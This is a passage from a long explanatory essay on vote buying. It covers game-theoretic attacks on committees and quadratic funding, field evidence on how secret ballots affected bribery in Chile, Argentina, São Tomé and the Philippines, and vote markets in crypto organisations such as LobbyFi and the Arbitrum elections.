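Whatever the others do, each member is $1 better off voting yes. All five therefore vote yes and the project passes 5–0, so no single vote is decisive. The developer pays $5, and the members lose $50,000 between them.

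The buyer must make more offers than the three votes he needs. With four offers, he wins 4–1 and pays $4, but with only three, he wins 3–2, every vote for him is decisive and he owes $30,003. Talking beforehand doesn't protect the members, because each gains by breaking a promise to vote no, but a binding agreement with penalties could. A unanimity rule would also make the attack expensive, since every "yes" vote would be decisive, but it would let any member block any project.

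The scheme works only if the developer can see how each member voted and the members believe he would pay $30,003 if the vote came out 3–2. If votes are secret, he can base payments only on the result. According to the fuller working paper, Dal Bó (2004), he must then compensate a majority in full, which here means about $30,000 instead of $5.

Public voting can still be the better choice for a board if members who vote for bad projects lose their seats, because a buyer must then cover that loss even when a vote isn't decisive. If losing a seat costs a member $500, the buyer needs four payments of $501, or $2,004. If the loss is large enough, public votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones, and the public can also remove the corrupt members. Dal Bó concludes that general elections should always be secret, while representatives should vote in public only if the people watching them are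 well informed and able to punish them.

A buyer can exploit the same weakness with a simpler offer. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies plain payments for "yes" votes in a committee whose members don't know how strongly the others object. In its three-member example, two votes pass the proposal, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer who pays only two members must offer each of them 1, for a total of 2, to be certain of winning. If he pays all three, each is less likely to be decisive. When the others accept below a loss of *v*, the chance of being decisive is 2*v*(1 − *v*), so a member whose own loss is *v* expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, so three bribes just above that amount are enough, and the total falls to about 8/9. In larger committees, the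 cheapest plan is always to bribe at least about 50 per cent more members than the buyer needs, or all of them if there are too few. Doubling both the size of the committee and the number of votes required less than doubles the cost of winning.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a related attack, devised by Andrew Miller, on systems that reward people for voting with the majority. Suppose the fund asks a jury of participants whether a clinic did the work it promised, and pays $10 to each juror who agrees with the majority. The clinic did nothing, but its director promises $11 to every juror who votes that it did the work, payable only if that side loses. A juror who expects the others to vote honestly can earn $11 by lying and $10 by telling the truth. One who expects the others to lie can earn $10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. Lying pays more in both cases,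 so the majority lies and the director owes nothing.

The fund could require a deposit from each juror and take the minority's deposits when the vote is close. The attack would still work, but the director would have to promise more than the deposit. The attack can fail if enough jurors tell the truth regardless of the money. The director then owes $11 to everyone who lied for him.

### How a contract makes the promise believable

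Besides the law and the secret ballot, Hacking Distributed names a third obstacle to vote buying: the seller can't be sure the buyer will pay. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, removes this obstacle.

The developer could put $30,003 into such a contract before the board votes. The contract would read the five recorded votes, pay each member $1 or $10,001 as promised, and return the rest. After a 5–0 vote he would get back $29,998. The members don't have to trust him, because he can't take the money out early.

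Hacking Distributed published working code for a simpler version, aimed at a poll in which Ethereum users voted with their coins. Users lock their coins in a contract, which uses them to vote "yes". After the poll, the contract returns the coins along with a share of a bribe pool. Anyone can pay into the pool, so many small buyers can fund bribes together without knowing one another.

The contract needs evidence that a computer can check. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues (2025), who study bribes paid to the people who maintain a blockchain, point out that digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs often provide it efficiently. The contract can then make the bribe and the act happen together, so neither side can cheat the other. A signed choice on a public ledger is this kind of evidence. An open contract has a drawback for the buyer, though, because the fund can read it too and may be able to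 see how many votes he bought.

### Directed budgets need no majority

A buyer can profit from Ana's directed budget without winning anything. If the clinic's director pays her $100 to direct her whole $1,000 to the clinic, the clinic is $900 better off, whatever the other participants do. He can buy any number of budgets at that price, and 1,000 of them would bring the clinic $1 million for $100,000. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) calls this kind of arrangement, in which a recipient pays the people who fund it, "vertical" collusion.

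Ana's choice and her vote are both cheap to buy, for different reasons. Her choice is certain to move $1,000, but she shares the benefit with everyone else who uses the project. If $1,000 for the library is worth $2 to her personally, a $100 kickback is worth fifty times as much. Her brother-in-law may not need to pay her. If she would pay $100 to avoid a family quarrel, threatening one affects her decision as much as a $100 bribe would, and may cost him nothing.

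Competition makes matters worse. An honest clinic that spends $950 of every $1,000 on patients can't offer Ana more than $50. A sham project that spends nothing can offer her $900 and keep $100. If participants sell to the highest bidder, the money goes to the projects that do the least, and the directed budget in effect becomes cash, minus a 10 per cent fee, despite the rule that nobody may keep the money.

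### Quadratic funding multiplies the gain

Some funding schemes ask people to give a little of their own money and add to it from a matching pool. Under quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed, a project that receives contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on is paid

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The formula favours projects with many supporters. One person who gives $100 produces a payout of $100. If 100 people give $1 each, the payout is 100², or $10,000, and the pool supplies $9,900 of it.

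Suppose Ana's fund adopted this rule for part of its money. The owner of a sham project pays 100 participants $5 each to contribute $1, which he also supplies. He spends $600 and receives $10,000, as long as the pool is large enough. He breaks even with six participants and profits from the seventh onwards. Each further participant adds more to the payout than the last, and the hundredth adds $199.

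Participants can also collude without an outside buyer. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses two project owners who back each other. If each has $100 and gives half to each project, each project receives (2√50)², or $200, and each owner gains $100. An owner whose partner doesn't reciprocate loses $50. Quadratic voting has the same weakness. In that system, a person's influence on an option is the square root of the points she spends on it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two voters who trade support each multiply their power by √2, or about 1.4.

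One remedy is to apply the formula to only a fraction of the payout and treat the rest as ordinary, unmatched contributions. With a fraction of one-tenth, the 100 bought accounts produce

0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $1,090

The owner's profit falls from $9,400 to $490, and he now needs more than 51 accounts to make any profit. But honest projects lose most of their matching money too, and a buyer with 1,000 accounts would still turn $6,000 into $100,900.

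Buterin proposed another remedy in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, which shrinks the match for each pair of contributors as the two give more money to the same projects. Under the original formula, two people who each put a huge sum into a sham project can take almost the entire pool. Under the new one, a group of *k* people can never extract more than *k*(*k* − 1)*M*, where *M* is an amount the designer sets. This works well against a few large colluders but less well against many small bought accounts. If *M* is $1, the 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, each earning a $1 match, and the owner still receives $5,050 for his $600.

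Receipts are especially useful to colluders in these schemes. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl describe 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project, receive $1 million and divide it equally, so that each gains $9,000. If one member secretly gives nothing, the payout drops to $980,100, but her share is still $9,801 and she keeps her $1,000, so she is $801 better off than if she had paid. If everyone reasons like this, the collusion fails. The group can survive if it shares the money only with members who can prove they contributed.

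### What raises the buyer's costs

Sellers may take the $20 and vote as they like. If half of them do, the buyer must pay 80,002 people to switch 40,001 votes, which doubles his bill to $1.6 million. If he also can't tell opponents from people who already support him, only 51 per cent of the voters he pays will be opponents, and the bill rises to about $3.1 million. That is still small beside $10 billion. For the clinic's director, the $100 kickback remains profitable as long as more than one seller in ten sends him the money. If he pays only after seeing a receipt, sellers can't cheat him.

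Rival buyers raise the price of an election much more. Suppose a rival would spend $2 million to buy votes back at $20 each. That would switch 100,000 votes, so the first buyer needs 140,001 to be safe, at a cost of $2.8 million. Dal Bó finds that a buyer can no longer capture a committee for nothing once two buyers compete, but that this can become possible again if entering the contest costs even a little. Competition may get voters a better price, but it doesn't return the decision to them, because the richer buyer still tends to win.

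Legal risk adds to every seller's price. A risk-neutral seller would want an extra $100 to accept a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine, which raises the price of a $20 vote to $120 and the cost of the election to $4.8 million. The $100 kickback rises to $200, which still leaves the clinic $800. In the quadratic scheme, the cost of each account rises from $6 to $106, so buying 100 accounts loses money, but 200 accounts cost $21,200 and bring in $40,000. Laws that punish few sellers, and only lightly, may therefore push a buyer towards a bigger operation.

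But a bigger operation is harder to hide. If each seller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the buyer, the probability that at least one does so is 98 per cent for a purchase of 40,001 votes and only 1 per cent for 100 directed budgets, so the law protects the board election better than it protects the budgets. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recommend auditing small groups that receive large sums and setting penalties far above the amount stolen, to make up for the cases that go undetected. If the fund catches one kickback in 100, and each brings the recipient $900, the penalty must exceed $90,000 per budget to remove the profit.

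Conscience may be the strongest protection for most people, and many would refuse to sell their vote for $20 or even $2,000. But the buyer needs only 40,001 of the 2,040,000 people who support the leading slate, and the clinic's director needs only one person. The buyer can win the election if he can find the least scrupulous 2 per cent of those supporters and they accept his price.

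## What secret ballots did to vote buying in real elections

When a country makes its ballot secret, vote buyers lose their proof of how people voted. The change has a known date, so researchers can compare elections before and after it. Chile is an unusually clear case. Until 1958, each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers, so a voter who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. In May 1958, a law replaced these with an official paper that listed all the parties.

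### Chilean landlords and their workers

Many families on Chile's large estates were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's land, often for generations. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, describe how landlords controlled these workers' votes. Only literate people could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, then took them to vote on election day. Landlords had little need to pay for obedience, because they could expel a family whenever they liked, and most inquilinos thought they lived better than the migrant labourers outside the estate.

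Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which traditionally represented the landowners, lost 16 percentage points of the vote in the half with fewer inquilinos and 30 points in the half with more. The extra 14 points roughly indicate how much of the vote the landlords' control had brought those parties. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

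A more detailed analysis supports this finding. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 percentage points higher in a municipality where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher than elsewhere. By 1965 this link had disappeared.

During those eight years, the Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, also became popular with rural voters, and many more people registered to vote. Baland and Robinson did not know how many of the new voters were inquilinos, so they repeated the analysis under six different assumptions. The results kept the same direction, although some lost statistical significance. The reform's effect also took time to develop. The conservative candidate still won the presidency in 1958, a few months after the reform, and the effect was smaller and less certain in the 1961 election.

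In related work on land prices, Baland and Robinson estimated that political benefits made up 25 per cent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. By that estimate, buyers of an estate were paying partly for its workers' votes.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because countries do not adopt secret ballots at random. Aidt and Jensen (2012), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that higher incomes, larger cities and better schooling had already made vote buying uneconomical, and that this led countries to reform their ballots. If they are right, the effect of the ballot estimated from a simple before-and-after comparison includes some of the effects of prosperity. The Chilean result is less open to this objection because every municipality received the new ballot at the same time.

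### How Argentine parties kept watch

In Argentina, parties could learn a lot about how people voted, even though people voted in private, because the parties printed the ballots. When Susan Stokes studied the country's elections in the early 2000s, voters used enclosed booths and put their ballots in opaque envelopes. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) quotes an organiser for the Peronists, the party best known for giving out goods at election time. The organiser described how party workers handed people a ballot in the taxi to the polling station and put them straight into the queue, so nobody could give them a different one. A voter could still swap ballots inside the booth, but the organiser thought only a really sneaky voter would.

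Stokes surveyed 1,920 voters in three provinces about two months after an election. Of the 734 with low incomes, 12 per cent said a party had given them goods, mostly food. About one in five of these recipients said the goods had influenced their vote. The true figures are probably higher. Only 7 per cent of the whole sample admitted to receiving anything, but 44 per cent said parties had given out goods in their neighbourhood.

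Stokes estimated that a very poor Peronist supporter had a 13 per cent chance of receiving goods and being influenced by them if they voted with a ballot from a party worker, and a 7 per cent chance if they took the ballot from the booth. This comparison would be misleading if parties had handed ballots to people who already intended to vote for them. Stokes doubts they did, because party workers said they concentrated on people who might change their minds.

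People in smaller towns were also more likely to receive goods and to say that the goods had influenced them. Party workers there are often lifelong neighbours who know a voter's job, family and opinions. One organiser claimed she could tell that a neighbour had voted the wrong way if he could not look her in the eye on election day.

Such guesses are unreliable, but Stokes's model shows why they can still be enough. The party and the voter expect to deal with each other at every election, and the party stops giving to anyone it catches voting for a rival. Asked how she treated such people, one Peronist organiser answered: "He's dead. He died, forever." A gift worth *b* to the voter wins her vote if her dislike of voting for the party is no greater than λ × *b*, where

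λ = βp / (1 − β + βp)

Here *p* is the chance that the party notices a betrayal, and β is how much the voter values a gift at the next election compared with the same gift now. If β is 0.9 and the party always notices, λ is 0.9. If the party notices only one betrayal in ten, λ is still 0.47, so the party keeps about half of its influence. If it notices one in a hundred, λ falls to 0.08. Ana's fund runs every year, which would give a local buyer the same advantage. A leak that exposes only a few participants each year could keep many others obedient.

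### Paying people to vote or to stay at home

A secret ballot hides how someone voted but usually not whether they voted. Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, used this to reinterpret the Argentine survey. A party can pay supporters who might otherwise stay at home, which Nichter calls turnout buying. Because these supporters already prefer its candidates, the party only has to check that they went to the polls.

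The two explanations predict different recipients. In Stokes's model, parties pay people who mildly oppose them, because strong supporters would vote for them anyway. In Nichter's, they pay strong supporters who would not otherwise vote. The survey fits neither prediction neatly. Nearly 60 per cent of the people who received goods from the Peronists called the party "good", which Stokes acknowledges does not match her model. But only 10 per cent of recipients called it "very good", compared with 31 per cent of those who received nothing, so the party does not seem to have favoured its strongest supporters. Nichter concluded that the data fit turnout buying better, while accepting that parties use both methods. The survey cannot fully settle the question, because people gave their opinions after the gifts had arrived, and the gifts may have improved those opinions.

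Buyers can also pay opponents to abstain. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied voting and newspaper reports in New York State from 1870 to 1916, when turnout fell across the northern United States. One theory was that the secret ballot had ended rural bribery, so people who used to vote for money stopped voting. Cox and Kousser found that neither this theory nor its main rival fit the evidence well on its own, so they combined the two. After the secret ballot was introduced, newspapers reported less vote buying but more payments to people who stayed at home. Vicente (2007), in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, reports that parties in the West African country of São Tomé and Príncipe still bribe their opponents' supporters to stay at home.

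Vote buyers in Britain could also pay people to abstain after the secret ballot was introduced in 1872. *Voter participation in nineteenth century British parliamentary elections* points out that the secret ballot made it difficult to check how paid voters had voted, but a buyer could still easily check whether people paid to abstain had stayed away.

A leaked document shows how a modern party combined these methods. Before the 2017 election for governor of the State of Mexico, consultants advised the governing party, the PRI, on campaigning in 730 of the state's 6,459 precincts. They recommended raising turnout in its strongholds, lowering it where the opposition was strong and winning over undecided voters elsewhere. The document marked some precincts for an election-day drive, which party brokers described as handing out cash. Turnout there was about 10 percentage points higher than in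 similar precincts. Because the document records advice rather than payments, part of the difference may have come from ordinary campaigning.

Payments to vote raise turnout and payments to abstain lower it, so the effect disappears when all the precincts marked for any kind of vote buying are pooled. This helps to explain why research on handouts has produced such weak results. Across 41 estimates, mostly from surveys, people who had received an offer were only 1.5 percentage points more likely to vote, a difference that could be due to chance. The surveys usually asked whether a party had offered something in return for a vote, as a survey of 17 African countries did, but not what the party wanted the person to do.

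In a survey of lower-income Mexicans after the 2021 elections, about 17 per cent reported a vote-buying offer. Of these offers, 54 per cent were for voting for a particular party, 20 per cent were for turning out, with or without a request to support a party, and 2 per cent were for staying at home. Turnout buying therefore explains only part of why vote buying persists under the secret ballot, since many offers are still for a particular vote, even though parties can't see how people vote.

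### Gifts that nobody enforces

One reason to buy votes without proof of how people voted is that some people return the favour. A resident of São Tomé said vote buying was the only good thing politicians provided, then added, "Anyway, I can vote for whoever I want." Vicente tested whether the money influenced people who could vote as they liked.

Before the presidential election of July 2006, the country's electoral commission sponsored a door-to-door campaign against vote buying in randomly chosen areas. Green reports in *Brief 20* that canvassers gave out 10,000 leaflets explaining that vote buying was illegal and told people to vote according to their conscience. Vicente's team surveyed 1,034 people before and after the election in 50 of the country's 149 census areas, some with the campaign and some without it.

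The campaign lowered turnout by 3 to 6 percentage points. It also helped the incumbent and hurt his challenger, by nearly 4 per cent each. Vicente suggests that the challenger suffered more because he entered the race late and bought votes closer to election day. In the published version of the study, Vicente (2014) concludes that vote buying brings more people to the polls and offsets some of the incumbent's advantage.

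This suggests that many people who took the money had not been voting as they pleased. If they had, a leaflet telling them to follow their conscience should have changed little. But most of the evidence comes from what people said about their own votes. In the 2007 draft, the official results moved in the same direction, but the effect was only borderline statistically significant. The leaflets may also have kept some people from voting by making politics look dirty, whether or not anyone had offered them money.

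A similar campaign in Uganda had the opposite political effect. Incumbents lost votes in the villages that received it, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Turnout rose, partly because challengers campaigned harder and bought more votes in places that incumbents had dominated. Warning voters can therefore change who buys votes without reducing vote buying.

In *Temptation in vote-selling*, Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2017) tested what kind of warning works, studying the 2013 local elections in Sorsogon City, the Philippines, where nearly every candidate bought votes. Campaign workers brought each voter a packet with the voter's name on it, usually containing cash attached to a sample ballot that the voter could take to the polling station as a guide. Candidates paid 250 to 500 pesos (then roughly $6 to $12) for a vote for mayor or vice-mayor, and 20 to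 100 pesos for a city council vote.

The researchers divided 883 voters at random into three groups. They invited one group to promise not to take money, and another to promise to vote according to their conscience even if they took it. The third group made no promise. Everyone rated the candidates before the election and said afterwards how they had voted. The researchers then counted those who had not voted for their favourite. People can change their minds for honest reasons, but these reasons should be about equally common in all three groups.

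In the council election, 47.1 per cent of the group without a promise switched away from their favourite. The invitation to refuse money lowered this share by 10.9 percentage points, but it had almost no effect in the races for mayor and vice-mayor, where the payments were several times larger. This difference also makes it less likely that people were lying to appear consistent, since they would have had at least as much reason to lie about the more important races.

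The promise to take the money but vote freely worked significantly less well, and may have done harm. J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy trials, reports that 57 per cent of people switched their vote in at least one race without a promise, compared with 50 per cent after the promise to refuse money and 62 per cent after the promise to vote freely. Hicken and colleagues suggest that the promise to vote freely gave people who would have refused the money a reason to accept it, and that they then found the gift harder to ignore in the polling booth than they had expected.

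Archbishop Sin of Manila had given Filipinos the same advice, to "take the bait, not the hook". Buyers seem to know who will find this advice hard to follow. Hicken and colleagues cite research from rural Paraguay, where parties directed payments to people who, in an experiment, had tended to return favours.

The result matters for any scheme that lets participants deceive a buyer, for example with a fake key or a secret second vote. The fund could advertise this feature by telling people to take the money and choose as they like. That might deter some buyers, but it could also persuade honest people to accept deals they then feel obliged to honour. The advice is safer for people under threat, because they rarely feel grateful to the person threatening them.

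### When voters doubt that the ballot is secret

A buyer can still influence a vote he can't see if the voter believes he can find out about it. In 2003, Stokes asked 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces whether party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted, even though the vote was secret. Thirty-seven per cent said yes, 51 per cent said no and the rest did not know.

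One woman said workers at a local Peronist office had told her which candidate her cousin voted for. She asked her cousin, who confirmed it. The party may have guessed from what it knew about the family. But every correct guess that people hear about makes the next threat more believable, and they probably hear less about the wrong ones.

Similar doubts exist where parties have no such network of neighbours. Before the 2010 elections in the United States, researchers sent some registered voters a letter explaining how the law protects ballot secrecy. Among people with no record of voting, the letter raised turnout by more than 3 percentage points, or about a fifth. It had no effect on those who had voted before. This suggests that some people don't vote because they doubt that their vote is secret, and that a plain explanation can reassure them.

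Phone cameras make some of these fears realistic. A voter who photographs her marked ballot gives a buyer much better evidence than a guess. If the rules allow it, she may still be able to deceive him by spoiling the photographed ballot and asking for another. A continuous video that ends with the ballot going into the box would be much harder to fake. Officials can forbid phones in the booth, but they have to enforce the ban without watching people mark their ballots.

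Ana has even less evidence that her choice is secret than these voters had, because she can't check an app's encryption as easily as she can check that a booth has a curtain. The clinic's director could tell her that a friend at the fund looks up names for him. Her fund therefore has to explain its secrecy in terms she can test. For example, it could let participants and their friends repeat the test in which a judge tries to tell who really chose the clinic.

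### How much of this applies to an app

All the secret ballots described so far were cast at polling stations. Chilean landlords could take their workers to the polls but could not follow them behind the screen. The Chilean result is good evidence that real privacy can free people even from someone who controls their home and job. It is much weaker evidence about an app that hides the choice from the public ledger but leaves the participant alone with the coercer.

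When the buyers are strangers, an app without receipts may prevent vote buying better than a polling station in a small town. Stokes argues that monitoring works best when the party's workers live among the voters. Paying such workers would cost more in middle-class areas, which may be why parties there rely more on advertising. Gifts from strangers also influence voters less. When an outside party opened a soup kitchen in a poor district of Lima shortly before Peru's 1985 elections, residents correctly predicted that it would close after election day, and the offer did not win them over. An anonymous online buyer also cannot rely on gratitude or watch voters' faces. But if the app produces a receipt, he no longer needs local knowledge and can use a program to buy votes from thousands of people.

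Most of the field evidence comes from poor communities and small gifts. In Stokes's estimates, the chance of receiving goods and being influenced by them fell from 13 per cent for the poorest voters to 0.2 per cent for the wealthiest. A bag of food would tempt few people in a rich country, but Ana controls $1,000, and a sham project could offer her hundreds of dollars of it back. The Philippine promise failed at about $6 to $12, although that money meant more in a city where 35 per cent of people were poor. A pledge screen in the app would cost little and might discourage small favours, but it probably would not stop a $100 kickback.

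Turnout buying carries over most directly, and it is far more profitable with a directed budget than with a vote. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients who never use their $1,000 budgets, and 70 per cent of them would choose the clinic if they did. The director offers each of them $20 to take part and checks a public list of participants to see who did. He spends $20,000 and the clinic receives $700,000, although he never sees what anyone chose.

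The same method is much less efficient in the board election. If a buyer pays 1,000 people from a group that favours his slate by 70 to 30, he gains 700 votes and gives his opponents 300, a net gain of 400. To overcome the 80,000-vote lead in the earlier example, he would have to pay about 200,000 people. At $20 each, that would cost $4 million, five times the $800,000 he would spend if votes were not secret and he could buy proven votes from the other side.

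Hiding the list of participants makes turnout buying harder only if people can't prove on their own that they took part. The app should therefore show everyone the same closing message, whether or not they made a choice.

Older elections had other small leaks. Stokes mentions automatic voting machines, introduced in New Jersey in 1890, whose clicks let party officials standing nearby work out the voter's choice. In India, parties could undermine secrecy by having ballot boxes emptied and counted several times during the day, until a 1994 reform outlawed this. An app can leak information in similar ways if the length of a network message depends on the user's choice, or if the fund publishes new totals every hour.

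## Deciding whether to allow open vote trading: evidence from crypto organisations

Most crypto organisations record every vote on a public ledger, so people who buy votes can usually check how anyone voted. Members vote with tokens that they are free to sell, and many see no harm in renting out the votes too. These organisations show what can happen when a scheme produces excellent receipts and nobody forbids vote trading.

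Much of the evidence comes from Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token decide on the network's spending and rules, with one vote per token. Holders who don't want to follow every proposal can keep their tokens and assign their votes to a delegate.

### How LobbyFi sells votes

LobbyFi is a marketplace for delegated votes. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, describe how it worked in early 2025:

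1. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of its sales. They can take the votes back at any time.
2. LobbyFi's team decides whether to offer the votes on a particular proposal, and at what price. If the team considers a proposal harmful, it can refuse to sell and vote against it.
3. A buyer can pay the fixed price in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and direct the whole block of votes.
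4. If nobody does, an auction decides. Supporters of each option add their bids together, and the option with the highest total gets the whole block, provided the bids reach a minimum of a tenth of the fixed price.
5. If the bids are too low, LobbyFi abstains. Its votes still count towards the minimum turnout.

The buyer needs no receipt from the individual holders, because LobbyFi casts all their votes. A secret ballot would therefore not have stopped this trade. At most, it would have made the buyer trust LobbyFi to vote as agreed.

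The votes cost far less than the tokens. When a proposal had an identifiable beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charged 1 per cent of the expected financial gain. In the first quarter of 2025, the fixed price for a block of about 19 million votes ranged from about 0.5 to 19 ETH, always less than 1 per cent of the tokens' value. On Optimism, a similar network where it had fewer votes to sell, LobbyFi offered them for 0.01 ETH, according to its *Delegate Communication Thread*.

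These prices are weak evidence of what thousands of small holders would accept. LobbyFi had 122 suppliers on Arbitrum, but one of them provided more than 92 per cent of the votes. When that holder joined, LobbyFi's share of the votes cast on a typical proposal rose from about 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

### Markets for votes that direct rewards

An older kind of vote market developed around Curve, a crypto exchange. Curve relies on people to deposit the currencies that its users trade, and rewards them with newly issued CRV tokens. Holders who lock up their CRV vote on how to divide these rewards between pools of deposits. A project that wants more deposits in its pool can pay these voters to support that pool. Convex, a separate service, collects locked CRV from many holders and lets holders of its own token direct the combined votes, so projects can pay Convex's token holders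 instead.

Hidden Hand runs a marketplace for such payments on several exchanges. A project offers a fixed sum per vote, or sets a limit on the total it will pay. Voters compare the offers and choose one, or delegate their votes to Hidden Hand, which casts them wherever they earn the most and takes 4 per cent of the proceeds. By early 2025, it had handled more than $35 million in payments.

These markets are more like Ana's directed budget than her board vote, because each vote moves some money and the buyer doesn't need a majority. If a vote sends $1.20 of rewards to a project's pool, the project can pay the voter $1 and still gain 20 cents. Colebrander and Nave note that the system favours projects with more money to spend, and that people vote for the highest payment rather than for what they believe in.

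Such payments do less damage at Curve than they would in Ana's fund. Curve offers rewards to attract deposits, so a project's bid roughly reflects what the deposits are worth to it. Ana's fund is meant to help patients and readers, but a clinic's bid for her $1,000 shows only how much of the money its director is willing to give back.

### The Arbitrum committee election of 2025

In April 2025, Arbitrum elected three members of a committee to oversee OpCo, a new body that would run some of its operations. In its sale notice, *OpCo*, LobbyFi valued a seat at about 66 ETH, made up of a year's pay and a bonus in ARB. It offered its whole block of votes for 5 ETH, on condition that the buyer give them all to one candidate.

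A user called hitmonlee.eth accepted. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, the buyer paid about $10,000 for 19.3 million votes, attached to tokens worth more than $6.5 million. That is about 52 cents per thousand votes, or 0.15 per cent of the tokens' value. The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for them and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

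CryptoSlate's report implies that the purchase won Schiarizzi the seat, but the official tally, Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, shows that he lost. These were the leading candidates:

| Candidate | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.6 (elected) |
| A.J. Warner | 50.2 (elected) |
| Frisson | 40.7 (elected) |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.3 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.3 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.4 |

Without the bought votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million votes and finished sixth. The bought votes could not have won a seat for any other losing candidate either. Breuer, the strongest of them, would have reached only 31.6 million. But if there had been five seats instead of three, the $10,000 purchase would have won Schiarizzi a seat.

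The purchase got around Arbitrum's existing rule against self-dealing. Candidates could give themselves no more than 33 per cent of their own voting power, and no more than they gave any other candidate. A candidate who bought LobbyFi's block for himself could not have followed this rule, because LobbyFi did not allow buyers to split the votes.

### Arbitrum's response

The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, asked delegates what to do. In the resulting forum thread, *DAO Discussion*, several opposed a ban, and some suggested paying ARB holders to delegate their votes to active members instead of selling them. Another proposal would cap the votes one voter could give a candidate. A cap of 10 million would have forced LobbyFi to spread the rest of its block across other candidates, although a marketplace could evade the cap by splitting its votes between accounts.

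JoJo, a delegate who also opposed a ban, argued in *DAO Discussion* that elections with many candidates and encrypted votes were the most exposed to vote buying. Support is divided among the candidates, so a block of bought votes can move one of them past several rivals, and encryption hides those votes as they are cast. Yes-or-no proposals are safer. Colebrander and Nave estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to pass a hostile proposal against organised opposition, while vote marketplaces and token lenders together could supply about 75 million.

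In November 2025, blockful, a company that studies the security of DAO voting, bought LobbyFi's votes for itself in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's 12 members can change the network's software in an emergency and veto proposals. blockful's *Governance Security* called the purchase, which cost 1.4 ETH, a stress test and promised that the company would resign if it won. Delegates who had held back some of their votes then used them to push blockful out of the six winning places. The company estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost about $8.5 million if the buyer had to own the tokens.

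Some delegates praised the test, but Entropy, a firm that works for Arbitrum, said that blockful had risked the network's credibility to draw attention to a known problem. The defence had worked, but blockful had announced its purchase within minutes. A hostile buyer would have stayed silent, and might have waited until the other delegates had cast their votes, which they could not change.

Arbitrum still did not ban vote trading. Its gaming fund, AGV, proposed that a candidate for the fund's council who won only because of bought votes should face a second vote, in which members could confirm or reject the result. Arbitrum DAO's *AGV*, the notice for the election that ended on 4 December 2025, reminded delegates of this policy. The last of the three winners received 35.7 million votes and the runner-up 26.3 million, so half of the block that LobbyFi sold in April would have been enough to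 change the result. The rule can work when one known marketplace casts a visible block of votes, but not when votes are bought in a private deal.

The committee that oversees OpCo held its next election in July 2026, again with encrypted votes. One candidate wrote in *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* that the race for third place could have gone either way. A small block of votes is valuable in a close race. Blocks for sale also gain influence when other voters leave. In 2026 Blockworks, then Arbitrum's second-largest delegate, announced that it was winding down its role.

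### The case for letting people trade votes

Ordinary voting gives someone who barely cares as much influence as someone with a lot to lose. Suppose a proposal would give each of 60 members $10 and cost each of the other 40 members $1,000. It passes 60 to 40, and the majority gains $600 in total while the minority loses $40,000. If the minority can pay 11 members of the majority $20 each to change sides, the proposal fails. Those 11 are better off, the minority has spent $220 to save $40,000, and the other 49 supporters each miss out on $10.

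In April 2022, a thief took $80 million from Tribe DAO, which ran a lending service. Members first voted to repay the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision after the core team raised legal concerns. Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, two other crypto organisations that had together lost about $21 million in the theft, publicly offered more than $9 million to members who would support repayment. In September 2022, Tribe DAO voted to repay everyone in full. The buyers acted in their own interest, but the payments also helped the other victims and made the organisation keep its original promise.

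Colebrander and Nave also give a hypothetical example, based on a real decision at the lending service Aave. In June 2023, Gauntlet, which assessed risks for Aave, recommended restricting loans secured by CRV tokens, against which Curve's founder had borrowed heavily. Members rejected the advice, and Aave came close to losing tens of millions of dollars when the price of CRV collapsed. If a vote market had existed, an outsider who trusted Gauntlet could have bought enough votes to protect Aave. But Curve's founder could have used the same market, and he had more to lose from the restriction than an outsider had to gain from it. An auction favours whoever personally has the most money at stake, and that person may be the one causing the problem.

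Defenders also point out that ARB pays its holders no income, so selling unused votes earns them something. But in the first quarter of 2025, LobbyFi sold only about 5 ETH's worth of votes, which gave holders a return of roughly 0.2 per cent for the quarter. It would have sold 81 ETH's worth if buyers had taken its fixed price on every eligible proposal.

Their most practical argument is that a ban would push the trade into private deals. Lampros DAO, a delegate group, said that LobbyFi's openness had let members find out who bought the votes in the committee election and for whom. LobbyFi announces what it will sell and at what price, which gives other voters time to react. Members also knew where the votes had gone because Schiarizzi passed on what the buyer had told him. An open market reveals only the buyers who are willing to be seen, because others can still use a private deal or a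 Dark DAO, a hidden program that buys votes by controlling how members' keys may be used.

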